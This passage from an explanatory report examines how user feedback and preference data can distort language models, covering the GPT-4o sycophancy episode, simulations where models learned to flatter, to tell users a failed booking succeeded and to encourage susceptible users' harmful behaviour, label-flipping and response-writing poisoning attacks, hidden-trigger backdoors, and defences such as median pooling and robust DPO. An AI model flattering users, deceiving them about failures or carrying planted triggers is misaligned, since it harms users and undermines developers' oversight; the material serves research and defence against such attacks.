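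OpenAI published its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, on April 29. The company blamed focusing too much on short-term feedback and not considering enough how people's use of ChatGPT develops over time. The programmer and blogger Willison (2025) called this account "relatively thin" and welcomed the more detailed one that followed on May 2.

According to the second account, the update combined the new reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings with other changes, including changes to memory and the use of more recent data. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check. Each change had looked beneficial when the company tested it separately.

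For example, suppose the primary signal scores an honest answer 0.4 points above a flattering one, and each of three changes shifts the comparison 0.15 points towards flattery. With any one change, the honest answer is still ahead by 0.25, and with any two it is ahead by 0.10. With all three, the flattering answer is ahead by 0.05, and training starts to favour it.

OpenAI had tested the combined model in several ways before the release:

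| Test | What happened |
|---|---|
| Automatic tests of skills and behaviour | Results looked good, but none of the tests required for release measured flattery |
| Safety tests | They dealt mostly with harm by malicious users |
| Hands-on trials by experts | Some testers felt that the model was slightly off |
| Trial with a small share of users | The users seemed to like the new version |

The company released the update because the numbers were good, and later called that decision wrong. The user trial was a poor check on the new signal because it also counted thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. If people reward flattery, a more flattering model will do well in both training and the trial.

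OpenAI then promised to treat problems with personality, reliability and deception as reasons to stop a release, even if the numbers look good. It also planned to add tests for flattery, let some volunteers try models early, and announce even small updates. In its first account, OpenAI had said it would weigh long-term satisfaction heavily and offer users a choice of personalities, since one default could hardly suit 500 million weekly users.

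Tests for flattery are hard to design, however. In *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) found five ways of measuring it, such as asking "Are you sure?" to see whether a model abandons a correct answer. None of the studies they reviewed measured whether people found the responses flattering.

It is still unclear how much users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed to the flattery. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that OpenAI attributed the flattery to overtraining on these ratings. OpenAI is more cautious in its second account. It calls its explanation an "early assessment", writes that each change "may have played a part", and considers it likely that user feedback amplified the shift. The most direct test would be to remove only the ratings signal and retrain the model, but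 neither account describes such an experiment. The separate tests before release can't settle the question either, because they didn't measure flattery.

### When only 2% of users reward bad advice

Five months before the GPT-4o update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed in simulations that training on approval can have worse effects than general flattery. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, they repeatedly fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, using KTO on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. Other language models played the users in four kinds of conversation.

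In one kind of conversation, the model tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to react badly when the model mentioned the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. In another, users talked about a temptation such as drugs or violence and rewarded the model for encouraging them, which it learned to do within a few rounds of training. Larger models from another family, with up to 27 billion parameters, also became more harmful.

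The researchers then made the therapy-like conversations more realistic by having only some users reward harmful encouragement. The background text described these users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent. Even when these users were only 2% of the total, the model learned to encourage their harmful behaviour and gave the rest appropriate advice. Other differences in the background text also produced this effect, so it didn't depend on the word "gullible".

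The other 98% of users don't outvote the susceptible 2%, because a language model's policy gives separate probabilities for each prompt, and here the prompt includes clues about the user. For prompts that suggest a susceptible user, nearly all the feedback favours encouragement. The size of the group affects how quickly the model learns the pattern, but not which answer earns the most approval from that group. If the model couldn't tell the users apart, encouragement would earn 49 thumbs-downs for every thumbs-up, and the majority would prevail. Hired raters carry less of this risk, because the model usually has no information about the person who will judge its answer.

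Two remedies didn't solve the problem. Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data, up to 75% of the total, had little effect on the harmful advice. The researchers also had GPT-4o-mini, a more capable model, remove conversations with harmful answers before training. This often reduced the harm, but in the booking task the model stopped lying about the error and learned to talk users out of the trip instead, for example by mentioning the weather. The filter missed many of these subtler answers.

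A developer relying on standard tests would not have noticed the problem. When 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model scored about the same as the original on public tests for sycophancy and toxicity, which contain none of the clues that triggered the behaviour. Adding safety examples improved some scores, but the harmful advice continued.

No real people took part, and the simulated users were built to reward bad answers, so the experiment can't show how common such users are. Williams and colleagues cite a concurrent study by Wen and colleagues, in which training on human feedback led models to mislead real evaluators about whether answers were correct. The later cases at OpenAI and Cursor confirm that models in commercial use can learn unwanted ways of earning a reward, but neither company reported that its model had singled out susceptible people. OpenAI found that ChatGPT's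 memory of a user sometimes made the flattery worse, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

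## How far can dishonest contributors change a model?

A dishonest contributor rewards an answer to change what other people get, whereas the simulated users in Williams and colleagues' experiments rewarded harmful advice because they liked it. In experiments on small open models, a few hundred false ratings changed which of two statements a model picked, but false facts rarely appeared when the model answered in its own words. Contributors who also wrote the responses were much more successful, and in some tests made a model praise a company in nearly every answer. How far a contributor can change a model depends largely on how much of each training example they control.

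### Contributors who control only the label

A hired rater who receives finished prompts and responses can lie only by picking the worse response, which flips the preference label. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, analyzed how such flips can change a model trained with DPO, which learns directly from preference pairs. They assumed a simplified, log-linear policy, which represents each response as a fixed list of numerical features, gives each feature a weight, and makes responses with a higher weighted total more likely. Training changes only the weights.

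In such a model, each flip has a fixed effect. In the earlier egg example, the model gave response A a 43% chance of being preferred. An honest label for A then pulls towards A with a strength of 0.57, and a false label for B pulls towards B with a strength of 0.43. Replacing one with the other changes the pull by 0.57 + 0.43 = 1. If the model had given A a 95% chance, the two strengths would have been 0.05 and 0.95, which also add up to 1. The flip therefore shifts the gradient, the direction and size of the training signal, by the same amount whatever the model has learned so far:

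$$\Delta g = \beta\,\big(\psi(x,y_w) - \psi(x,y_l)\big)$$

Here $\psi$ is the list of features, $y_w$ the response that the honest label preferred and $y_l$ the other one. An attacker who knows the whole dataset can look for a set of flips whose shifts add up to exactly what the desired policy requires. If $g^{\dagger}$ is the gradient of the honest data at that policy, which the flips have to cancel, the attacker needs at least

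$$\frac{\lVert g^{\dagger} \rVert}{2\beta}$$

flips. With $\beta = 0.1$ and a gradient of length 10, that is 50 flips. The real number may be much higher, because flips can pull in different directions. A hundred equally strong flips that all pull the same way move the gradient 100 times as far as one flip, but if they pull at right angles to one another they move it only ten times as far. For some datasets, Yang and colleagues can therefore prove that no attack with a given number of flips will reach its target.

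Their experiments are less informative about real attacks. In one, they took 50 comparisons based on Reddit votes, chose seven to flip, and made the resulting policy the target. Two search algorithms then found exactly those seven flips. But this setup guaranteed that a successful attack existed, so the test doesn't show whether seven flips could achieve anything an attacker would want. An ordinary rater also sees only a small part of the dataset, and in a real language model the effect of a flip changes as training proceeds.

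There is also some evidence from language models. *Best-of-Venom* (Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier attack in which Wang and colleagues flipped selected labels so that a model learned to write longer answers. The responses already varied in length, so the labels only had to favour the longer ones. Labels alone can hardly teach a model a specific claim that none of the responses contains.

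### Users who control the prompt and the rating

A chatbot user can get round that limit by putting the claim in the prompt. In the attack that Hillel and colleagues studied, the user has the model choose between a true and a false statement, and approves the answer when it contains the false one. The model still writes the response, as the service requires, but it repeats words the user supplied.

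This works best if the model gives the false answer about half the time. Suppose it does so with probability $p$. The user can reward the answer only when it appears, so a fraction $p$ of the attempts produce a usable example. At the start of training, each reward then raises the log-odds of the false answer by an amount proportional to $1-p$, since a response that the model already gives nearly every time has little room to become more likely. The average push per attempt is proportional to

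$$p(1-p)$$

which is largest at $p = 0.5$. There it equals 0.25, compared with 0.09 at 10% or 90% and about 0.01 at 1% or 99%. Marking down the true answer when it appears doubles the push but leaves the best value of $p$ the same.

(Hillel and colleagues also attribute the strong effect to prompts whose implied score, the log-ratio between the trained model and the reference model, starts near zero. That can't be the reason, because the two models are normally identical at the start and the score is then zero for every response.)

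Getting the models to give the false answer close to half the time was easy. The study's two small models, Qwen 2.5-7B and Zephyr-7B-beta, gave it 47% and 68% of the time, respectively. Even at 68%, the push is 87% of its maximum. GPT-5 gave the false answer 43% of the time, but the researchers only tested whether it would produce such answers and did not train it on them.

A reward in this artificial situation is useful to an attacker only if it changes the model's answers to ordinary questions. To test this, the researchers fine-tuned Zephyr on 2,000 examples using KTO, the method for single thumbs-ups and thumbs-downs. They poisoned 200 of the examples and took the rest from a public dataset of ordinary feedback. The false content consisted of claims about two invented animals, four false financial news stories, and code that skips a standard security check.

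The table shows how often the trained model gave the answer the attacker wanted.

| Content | Choosing between two options | Answering an open question |
|---|---|---|
| Invented animals | 65% (5% before training) | Mostly absent |
| False financial news | 80.7% (34% before training) | Mostly absent |
| Insecure code | 53% | 60% |

The 65% came from prompts that also contained the question the researchers later used to test the model. When the prompts didn't contain that question, the figure was 51%. The model's score on a short test of general knowledge barely changed, so a developer who checked only such scores would have missed the attack.

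For the financial news, the researchers also varied the amounts of false and ordinary feedback. One hundred examples of false feedback were enough to produce a statistically significant effect. When they were mixed with 10,000 ordinary examples, the model still chose the false headline 73% of the time. Without the attack, it would have chosen that headline 34% of the time, because small models often guess on such questions. The false feedback accounts for the difference of about 39 percentage points.

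### Choosing a false statement is easier than writing one

In the two-option test, the false statement only has to be more likely than the true one. When somebody asks a chatbot an open question about an unfamiliar animal, the false claim has to be more likely than anything else the model could write. In 45 training runs with different mixtures, Hillel and colleagues found that the model went back to its original answers about the animals and the news, even with datasets of 5,000 examples of which 40% were poisoned. False content appeared in 16% of the open answers in a preliminary experiment with 10,000 examples, but half of those examples were poisoned, and no ordinary user could supply half of a large company's feedback.

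The results were different for insecure code, where only 200 poisoned examples led to the flaw in 60% of the programs. Hillel and colleagues suggest that strengthening something a model already does is easier than making it contradict what it has learned. Code that skips the security check is common, so a model has already seen a good deal of it, and a program with the flaw still works. A model that has never encountered a "wag", however, has to replace its usual answer with an invented one. So the more serious risk in this study is that poisoned examples will reinforce a bad habit the model already partly has, rather than teach it a new falsehood.

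The researchers also tested an attacker who can write training examples directly. With the same 200 poisoned examples out of 2,000, the model chose the false statement 97% of the time and produced it in 93% of open answers. Both kinds of attacker could use the same false sentences, but with different prompts. An attacker with direct access can pair the falsehood with the plain question, whereas a user needs a special prompt to get the model to produce it, and that prompt becomes part of the training example. The model can then learn to prefer the false sentence in response to the special prompt and still answer the plain question correctly.

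The choice of training method also made a large difference. When the researchers replaced KTO with DPO and kept the same share of poisoned data, they reported 11% for the two-option test and 5% for open answers, and called these effects "comparable" to those of KTO. It isn't clear whether 11% is the final rate or the increase, but the rate started at 5%, so it ended at about 16% at most, far below 65%. The experiment still suggests that DPO is somewhat vulnerable.

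All of these experiments used open models and simulated feedback logs. Hillel and colleagues note that commercial services may have safeguards outsiders can't examine, and say they contacted major providers about the weakness.

### Contributors who also write the responses

Volunteers in a project such as OpenAssistant can write the responses too, as can anyone who publishes a preference dataset. Baumgärtner and colleagues tested what such a contributor could achieve.

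The researchers tried to make a model mention a chosen company or group and either praise or criticise it. They used six targets, including Coca-Cola, Pfizer and refugees. They had another language model rewrite good answers to mention the target, then added preference pairs that marked the rewritten answers as better. These false pairs made up 1% of one dataset and 4.6% of another.

A reward model trained on the mixture scored the planted answers above the best original ones in 80% to 95% of cases, on average across the targets. Its accuracy on honest pairs stayed at about 72%. The language model, FLAN-T5 with 11 billion parameters, then went through three rounds of best-of-N training. In each round it generated 32 answers to every prompt, the reward model picked the best, and the language model trained on those picks.

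Through this loop, a model that rarely mentions the target can come to mention it in most of its answers. If the model mentions the target in 5% of its answers, a set of 32 answers has a 1 − 0.95³² = 81% chance of including at least one that mentions it. A reward model that scores such mentions highly will usually select an answer that contains one, so the next version of the language model learns mostly from these answers. In the experiments, the attack succeeded every time the model mentioned the target in more than 5.3% of its answers before the first round.

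Baumgärtner and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the planted mentions increased over the rounds and reached at least 10% of answers. By this standard, 18 of the 24 combinations of target, tone and dataset succeeded. In 10 of the 12 attempts at praise, the model ended up praising the target in at least 95% of its answers. Criticism was harder to plant, and in five cases it appeared in at most 3% of answers. A company would soon notice a chatbot that mentions Coca Cola in every answer, so an attacker would probably aim for a weaker effect or for certain topics only, which the researchers didn't test.

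They also used just one family of models, and *PoisonBench*, a benchmark from the same year, shows how much that matters. Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) trained 22 models with DPO on data in which 3% of the pairs favoured answers mentioning Tesla, Starbucks, Trump or immigration. The mentions were meant to appear only after a certain phrase in the prompt. Much of the research on poisoning concerns hidden triggers like this, which let a model behave normally in ordinary tests. Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, planted them in data that raised a model's benchmark scores, which gives developers a reason to use the data.

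The figures below show how many percentage points more often a poisoned model mentioned the target than a clean model did.

| Model | Least successful target | Most successful target | Average of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-1.5-9b | 0.1 | 1.8 | 0.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8b | 0.8 | 47.0 | 18.4 |
| Llama-2-7b | 4.3 | 95.9 | 66.9 |
| Qwen-2.5-7b | 1.7 | 77.7 | 31.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-14b | 72.1 | 83.7 | 78.3 |
| Qwen-2.5-32b | 18.5 | 76.8 | 54.0 |
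| Qwen-1.5-14b | 64.8 | 97.5 | 81.9 |

Larger models were not reliably safer. In the Qwen-2.5 family, the 14-billion-parameter model was easier to poison than both the smaller and the larger one shown here. The effect also varied by topic. The same data almost completely changed Llama-2-7b's answers about Trump but had little effect on its answers about Tesla. Fu and colleagues suggest differences in earlier training data, design and training methods as likely causes, but they can't say which one matters. Results for one model and one topic, including those of Hillel and colleagues, are therefore a poor guide to results for other models and topics.

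### False data at more than one stage

Baumgärtner and colleagues' attackers had a further advantage because their planted answers went into both the reward model's training data and the example answers from which the language model first learned. When the researchers used a reward model trained on clean data to choose among the poisoned model's answers, it rarely picked one with the planted mention until most of the answers contained one.

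Sanderson, Wang and colleagues studied such combinations systematically in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026). They first fine-tuned models on example answers, including refusals of harmful requests, and then trained them on preferences. The attacker wanted the finished model to comply with harmful requests that contained a certain phrase. The results below are for the smallest model, which had 1.7 billion parameters, with DPO as the second stage.

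| Share of refusals poisoned | Share of preference pairs poisoned | Harmful requests obeyed |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 4% | None | 0% |
| None | 1.5% | 92.8% |
| 0.5% | 1% | 100% |
| 2% | 0.5% | 60.8% |

Poisoning 2% of the refusals was enough to make models obey more than 90% of the harmful requests, but subsequent training on honest preferences suppressed this effect. Even so, a small amount of poisoned data in the first stage reduced the amount needed in the second.

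The researchers present the second and third rows as two ways of dividing the same total of 1.5%. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the percentages refer to different datasets. Moving half a percentage point from one stage to the other therefore changes the number of false examples, and 0.5% of the 4,500 refusals is only about 22. Splitting the attack also brought only a modest gain here, since the attack on preferences alone already worked most of the time and succeeded every time with 2% of the pairs.

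The combination mattered far more with PPO, where the model writes its own responses and a reward model scores them. Poisoning only the refusals had almost no effect after training, and nor did poisoning only the reward model's pairs, at rates up to 5%. Together they made the larger models obey harmful requests, but not the smallest. A likely reason is that a reward can strengthen only responses the model gives, which also limits Hillel and colleagues' users. The poisoned refusals make the harmful response appear now and then, and the poisoned reward model rewards it.

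An attacker therefore gains from access to both kinds of data. Two attackers who don't coordinate seem to gain much less. When Sanderson and colleagues had a separate attacker plant a different phrase at each stage, the phrase planted during preference training had most of the effect with DPO, and neither phrase had much effect with PPO.

### Does the number or the share of false examples matter?

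Collecting more feedback makes an attack harder if the attacker needs a fixed share of the training data, such as 1%, but not if the attacker needs a fixed number of examples, such as 100. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence for a fixed number, though not from preference feedback. The researchers trained models from scratch on ordinary text and added documents that taught the models to write gibberish after a certain phrase.

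The models had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and the largest was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. In every case, 250 poisoned documents were enough for the attack to succeed, while 100 were not. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. The team found the same pattern when they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on example answers. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples and hardly on how much clean data accompanied them.

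Hillel and colleagues' experiment with false news led them to the same conclusion about ratings. They suggest that the false examples all push the model in one direction, while ordinary feedback does little to offset them because it concerns other topics. For example, ten thousand ratings of recipes and essays contain nothing to counter a false story about the S&P 500.

In theory, by contrast, an attacker who flips labels needs more flips as the amount of honest data grows. In Yang and colleagues' model, the attacker has to cancel a gradient that is a sum over all the honest comparisons. Doubling the amount of honest data of the same kind roughly doubles the gradient's length, and with it the minimum number of flips. Yang and colleagues also cite a result by Nika and colleagues that the number of false pairs an attacker must add grows in proportion to the size of the original dataset.

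These findings are compatible if the attackers have different goals. An attacker who wants to control the model's entire policy has to outweigh all the honest examples, while one who wants to change a single answer has to outweigh only the examples that bear on it. Suppose 100 false thumbs-ups support the claim that wags exist. If nobody else rates that claim, another million ratings on other subjects may make little difference. But if 300 honest users see it and mark it down, thumbs-downs outnumber thumbs-ups by 200, and KTO pushes the model away from the claim. The attack's success therefore depends on the attacker's share of the feedback on that subject, which makes rare subjects the easiest targets. Policy shaping has the same weakness in states that the agent rarely visits.

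In *PoisonBench*, Fu and colleagues found that the effect of an attack grew with the logarithm of the poisoned share. But in a dataset of fixed size, the number of poisoned examples rises with the share, so the result doesn't show which of the two determines the effect. Hillel and colleagues' KTO experiments with open questions about the animals and the news don't show this either, because the only mixture with a reported effect had both the most poisoned examples and the highest share.

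Even if an attack's success depends on the number of false examples, only those that reach training count, and a user may have to submit far more. If a company trains on a random 1% of its ratings, a user has to submit about 10,000 false ratings to get 100 into the training data. Some other ways of selecting data help the attacker. When Han and colleagues raised the share of responses with a heart from 0.1% to 10%, a response with a heart became about 110 times as likely to enter the training set as one without.

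Later training may also undo some of the damage. Souly and colleagues taught a model to switch from English to German after a certain phrase, and the habit slowly weakened as they continued training on clean text. The rate depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned data, in ways they couldn't explain. Nobody in these studies followed a model through repeated rounds of fresh user feedback, which is how Cursor updates its models. In such a system, honest feedback might gradually remove a false claim, or the attacker might keep sending more false feedback.

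### Rigged votes and deployed models

Dishonest votes on Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, affect a model's reputation but not its answers. Their effect depends on their share of the total, because every honest vote on the same two models dilutes them. Suppose two equally good models have split 1,000 honest votes evenly. Fifty false votes for one of them raise its share of wins to 52.4%. With 10,000 honest votes, the same fifty would raise it to only 50.2%, and reaching 52.4% would take 500. Even a small lead can decide which of two nearly equal models ranks higher.

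The votes could affect a model's behaviour if a developer trained on them, much as false ratings did in Hillel and colleagues' experiments.

Those experiments, like the others on preference data, used open models that the researchers trained themselves. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned a commercial model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, through its public interface, but they supplied the whole dataset and didn't have to get false examples past a company's selection of training data. The GPT-4o update shows that users' clicks can help to change a chatbot used by millions, although OpenAI didn't blame an attacker. The laboratory results show that feedback poisoning is possible, but not that anyone has done it to a deployed language model.

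Outsiders would struggle to prove that dishonest contributors had changed a model. Zephyr chose false financial headlines 34% of the time before anyone had poisoned it, so a false answer from a chatbot is weak evidence of an attack. To confirm one, the developer would have to find the ratings that supported the false claim, check whether they came from a few accounts, and retrain the model without them to see whether the claim disappeared.

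## How can pooled feedback be made harder to manipulate, and at what cost?

Developers can change how they combine feedback, how they train on it, or whose feedback they accept. Each defence stops only some attacks, and nearly all also reduce the influence of honest people with unusual views.

### Averages, medians and the reason to exaggerate

Suppose five people vote on how detailed a chatbot's answers should be, on a scale from 0 to 10, and they want 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8. The average is 5. If the person who wants 8 reports 10 instead, the average rises to 5.4, which is closer to what that person wants. The median, which is the middle value when the reports are in order, is also 5, and it stays at 5 after the same lie. That person could move the median only by reporting less than 5, which would lower it. The others can't gain by lying either. The person who wants 4, for example, could raise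 the median by reporting 9 but could not lower it.

A pooling method is strategyproof if nobody can get a result they like better by misreporting, whatever the others report. On a single scale, the median is strategyproof as long as each person prefers results closer to their own ideal.

The median removes the incentive to exaggerate by ignoring how far each report lies from the middle. Someone who can't use the chatbot at all below a setting of 8 therefore has no more influence than someone with a slight preference for 8. The median also offers little protection against a person with several accounts. Two fake accounts that report 10 raise it from 5 to 6, and four raise it to 8, whereas they would raise the average only to 7.2. Finally, a strategyproof method doesn't stop an attacker who really wants the model to mislead other people, because the attacker can report that wish truthfully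 and have it counted like any other vote.

### What one strategic contributor can do

Responses differ in many ways at once, which gives contributors more room to manipulate the result. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) represents each response as a list of features and each contributor as a list of weights, one per feature. The paper examines a method called Pessimistic Social Welfare, which estimates everyone's weights from their comparisons and then looks for the policy with the highest total value.

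In one of their examples, response 1 has 0.5 units each of two features, which could be brevity and detail. Response 2 has 0.75 units of brevity and no detail. Anna values only brevity and Ben values only detail.

| | Response 1 | Response 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Value to Anna | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Value to Ben | 0.5 | 0 |
| Total if both are honest | 1.0 | 0.75 |
| Value to Anna according to her false report | 0 | 0.75 |
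| Total with Anna's false report | 0.5 | 0.75 |

If Anna and Ben are both honest, the method picks response 1. But if Anna labels her comparisons as though she disliked detail as much as she likes brevity, it picks response 2. Her real benefit rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and Ben's falls from 0.5 to 0. The same lie works against MaxMin-RLHF, a method designed to help the worst-off contributor.

In a larger group, one liar can make the result almost worthless. Kleine Buening and colleagues construct a case in which everyone except the liar mildly values response 1. Response 2 is worth almost nothing to anyone, but it has a large amount of a feature that no one cares about. The liar claims to value that feature as strongly as the method allows, which is just enough to outweigh everyone else combined. A developer could defeat this particular lie by scaling everyone's weights to the same overall size,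 but then people who care a little would count as much as people who care a lot.

### What strategyproofness costs

Ruling out such lies completely can greatly reduce the total benefit. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that in the worst case, a strategyproof method with $k$ contributors achieves at most $1/k$ of the greatest possible total benefit, however much data it has.

The proof relies on the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem from voting theory. If people may rank three or more options in any order, a strategyproof voting rule must either always pick one fixed voter's favourite or choose between only two fixed options. Suppose the rule always picks Anna's favourite answer. That answer is worth 1 to her and nothing to nine other people, while her second choice is worth almost 1 to all ten. The rule therefore produces a total value of 1 instead of nearly 10.

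The median escapes this theorem because it applies where some rankings can't occur. On the scale from 0 to 10, nobody whose ideal is 8 would rank 2 above 6. Kleine Buening and colleagues use a similar restriction in their own algorithm, Pessimistic Median of MLEs (maximum likelihood estimates), which has four steps:

1. Estimate each contributor's weights from that person's own comparisons.
2. Find the range of weights that would also fit those comparisons reasonably well.
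3. For each feature, take the median weight across all contributors.
4. Choose the policy that does best under the least favourable medians that the ranges allow.

The restriction is that the developer must be able to adjust each feature independently, so that contributors in effect vote on each one separately. Real answers rarely allow this, since adding detail usually makes an answer longer.

Even then, the algorithm is only approximately strategyproof, because errors in the estimated weights can let someone gain by lying. The limit on that gain shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons per person, so quadrupling the comparisons halves it. The comparisons must also cover everything a lie could make the model do, including behaviour that no honest contributor wants.

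More contributors bring the median closer to its long-run value, but they also increase another part of the possible loss. If the number of contributors doubles, each must provide four times as many comparisons to keep that part constant. The method therefore suits a small panel of paid raters better than a chatbot's users, who may give feedback only once a month.

Kleine Buening and colleagues also claim that the algorithm approaches the best possible policy as contributors and comparisons increase. Their proof assumes that the median of many people's weights is close to the average, which is false when opinions are lopsided. In the earlier example of the chatbot for college applicants, suppose 80% of users weight a mention of the Pell Grant at −1 and 20% weight it at +10. The average is +1.2, so mentioning the grant brings the greatest total benefit, but the median stays at −1 however many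 users join in the same proportions. Using the median limits how much a single liar can change the result, but here it also overrules a minority with an urgent need.

### Correcting random errors

Instead of discouraging false labels, a developer can try to train in a way that tolerates them. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, assume that every label has the same probability $\varepsilon$ of being the wrong way round. This flip rate corresponds to $1 - C$ in Advise. They replace the DPO loss with

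$$\hat{\mathcal{L}}_{\varepsilon} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\mathcal{L}(y_w, y_l) - \varepsilon\,\mathcal{L}(y_l, y_w)}{1 - 2\varepsilon}$$

where $\mathcal{L}(y_w, y_l)$ is the ordinary loss for the label as given and $\mathcal{L}(y_l, y_w)$ is the loss for the opposite label.

In the egg example, where the model gave response A a 43% chance of being preferred, a label for A has a loss of 0.85 and a label for B has a loss of 0.55. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the corrected losses are 0.95 and 0.45. If the contributor really prefers A, the developer sees a label for A 80% of the time and a label for B 20%. The average corrected loss is then 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.45 = 0.85, which equals the original loss for a label for A, so the mistakes cancel out on average.

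The correction counts each label for more than its normal weight and subtracts some of the opposite label. This also magnifies chance variation, so the developer needs more data.

| Flip rate $\varepsilon$ | Weight of the given label | Weight of the opposite label | Data needed for the same accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 × |
| 0.1 | 1.13 | −0.13 | 1.6 × |
| 0.2 | 1.33 | −0.33 | 2.8 × |
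| 0.4 | 3 | −2 | 25 × |
| 0.49 | 25.5 | −24.5 | 2,500 × |

The last column follows from Chowdhury and colleagues' limit on the error, which is proportional to $1/\big((1-2\varepsilon)\sqrt{n}\big)$ for $n$ comparisons and a flip rate of $\varepsilon$. At a flip rate of one half, the labels are random, so the limit becomes infinite and more data doesn't help. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts most real annotation noise between 5% and 20%, where the correction still requires a manageable amount of extra data.

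The developer rarely knows $\varepsilon$, so Chowdhury and colleagues suggest trying several values and checking each on data kept out of training. When they randomly flipped labels in a dataset of film reviews and in Anthropic's data on helpfulness and harmlessness, their method performed better than plain DPO and the other methods they tested.

However, the correction also treats honest disagreement as error. If a share $q$ of contributors prefers A, training with the corrected loss leads the model to predict a share of

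$$\frac{q - \varepsilon}{1 - 2\varepsilon}$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the correction turns a real split of 60 to 40 into 67 to 33, and a split of 80 to 20 into 100 to 0. In the second case, the corrected model treats every minority answer as a mistake.

### Why chosen lies are harder to correct

Random errors are spread evenly across subjects and go in different directions, but an attacker can concentrate false answers on one subject. Suppose that 100 of 100,000 comparisons concern one news story, and the attacker flips 90 of them. The flip rate is 90% for that story but only 0.09% overall, so a correction based on the overall rate changes almost nothing.

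The correction can even help the attacker. In the egg example, flipping one label changed its pull on the model by 1. With the corrected loss, the same flip changes it by $1/(1-2\varepsilon)$, or 2.5 when $\varepsilon$ is 0.3. Honest labels get the same boost, so random flips still cancel out, but false labels that all pull one way have a larger combined effect.

*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) presents defences against attacks that reverse preference labels. In a log-linear model, each flip has a fixed effect, so a developer can calculate its size before training from the difference between the two responses' features, without knowing which labels are false. The Trim-K method removes the $K$ pairs whose flips would have the largest effect, where $K$ is the highest number of false labels the developer expects. A softer version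 keeps those pairs but gives them less weight. Either version can include an extra penalty for moving away from the reference model.

The researchers trained a log-linear model on 160,000 comparisons based on Reddit votes, after flipping 30% of the labels. They flipped random pairs, the pairs with the largest effects, or pairs chosen to push the model towards a particular policy. The table shows the KL divergence between each resulting policy and one trained with plain DPO on clean labels, so lower is better. In each case, the noise-corrected method and Trim-K received the true number of flips.

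| Method | No attack | Random pairs | Largest effects | Chosen policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 0 | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| Noise-corrected DPO | 0 | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
| Trim-K | 0 | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Plain DPO with penalty | 0.069 | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trim-K with penalty | 0.069 | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| WDPO | 0.096 | 0.098 | 0.101 | 0.103 |

Noise-corrected DPO was the best method against randomly flipped preference labels. But when the attacker tried to steer training toward a chosen policy, noise-corrected DPO ended up almost four times as far from the clean result as plain DPO did.

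Trim-K did very well when the attacker flipped exactly the pairs it removes. Against the chosen policy, Trim-K removed only 42% of the false labels, so it discarded more honest labels than false ones and did slightly worse than no defence. Adding the penalty helped much more than trimming did.

WDPO, an existing method designed for training data that differ from the data the model later receives, came closest to the clean result under this last attack. But its result was nearly the same without any attack. WDPO penalises movement away from the reference model, so it probably learned less from every label, true or false.

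When the attack is small, the defences can make the result worse than having no defence. In a further test with 6,000 pairs from each of three datasets, Yang and colleagues flipped 5% of the labels to push the model towards a chosen policy. Every method with the penalty ended up further from the clean result than plain DPO. On the Reddit data, for example, the distance was 0.030 with the penalty and 0.015 with plain DPO. The methods that combined trimming with the penalty beat plain DPO on all three datasets only when the attacker flipped 20% or more of the labels. Yang and colleagues call their 30% setting a severe stress test, not an estimate of real attacks. Their measure averages over many prompts, so a single false claim about an invented animal would barely change it.

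Yang and colleagues prove a limit on the harm from any $K$ flips, but the limit doesn't show that trimming helps. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 pairs have an effect of 2, the rest have an effect of 0.5, and the attacker can flip ten. With plain DPO, the flips can shift the average gradient by at most 10 × 2/1,000 = 0.020. Trimming the ten pairs with the largest effects lowers this limit to 10 × 0.5/990, or about 0.005. But removing those pairs also shifts the gradient, by up to 0.025 according to the general formula. The combined limit is 0.030, which is worse than the limit for plain DPO, and the same holds for any other set of effects. The real shift may be much smaller if the removed pairs resemble the others. Yang and colleagues themselves warn that their guarantee can't be used to rank the methods.

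Trimming also discards more of some contributors' feedback than others'. It removes comparisons between very different responses, such as a refusal and a full answer, where a person's judgement may matter most.

Methods for learning from a fixed dataset differ in what they assume an attacker can change. According to Kleine Buening and colleagues, a method by Mandal and colleagues assumes that an attacker can manipulate both the behaviour shown and the feedback on it in a limited share of the samples. This fits volunteers who write responses as well as labels. Methods by Bukharin and colleagues and by Cheng and colleagues assume that the attacker only flips preferences. All these methods measure the attack as a share of the whole dataset, so they can miss an attacker who targets one rare subject.

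### Screening accounts and labels

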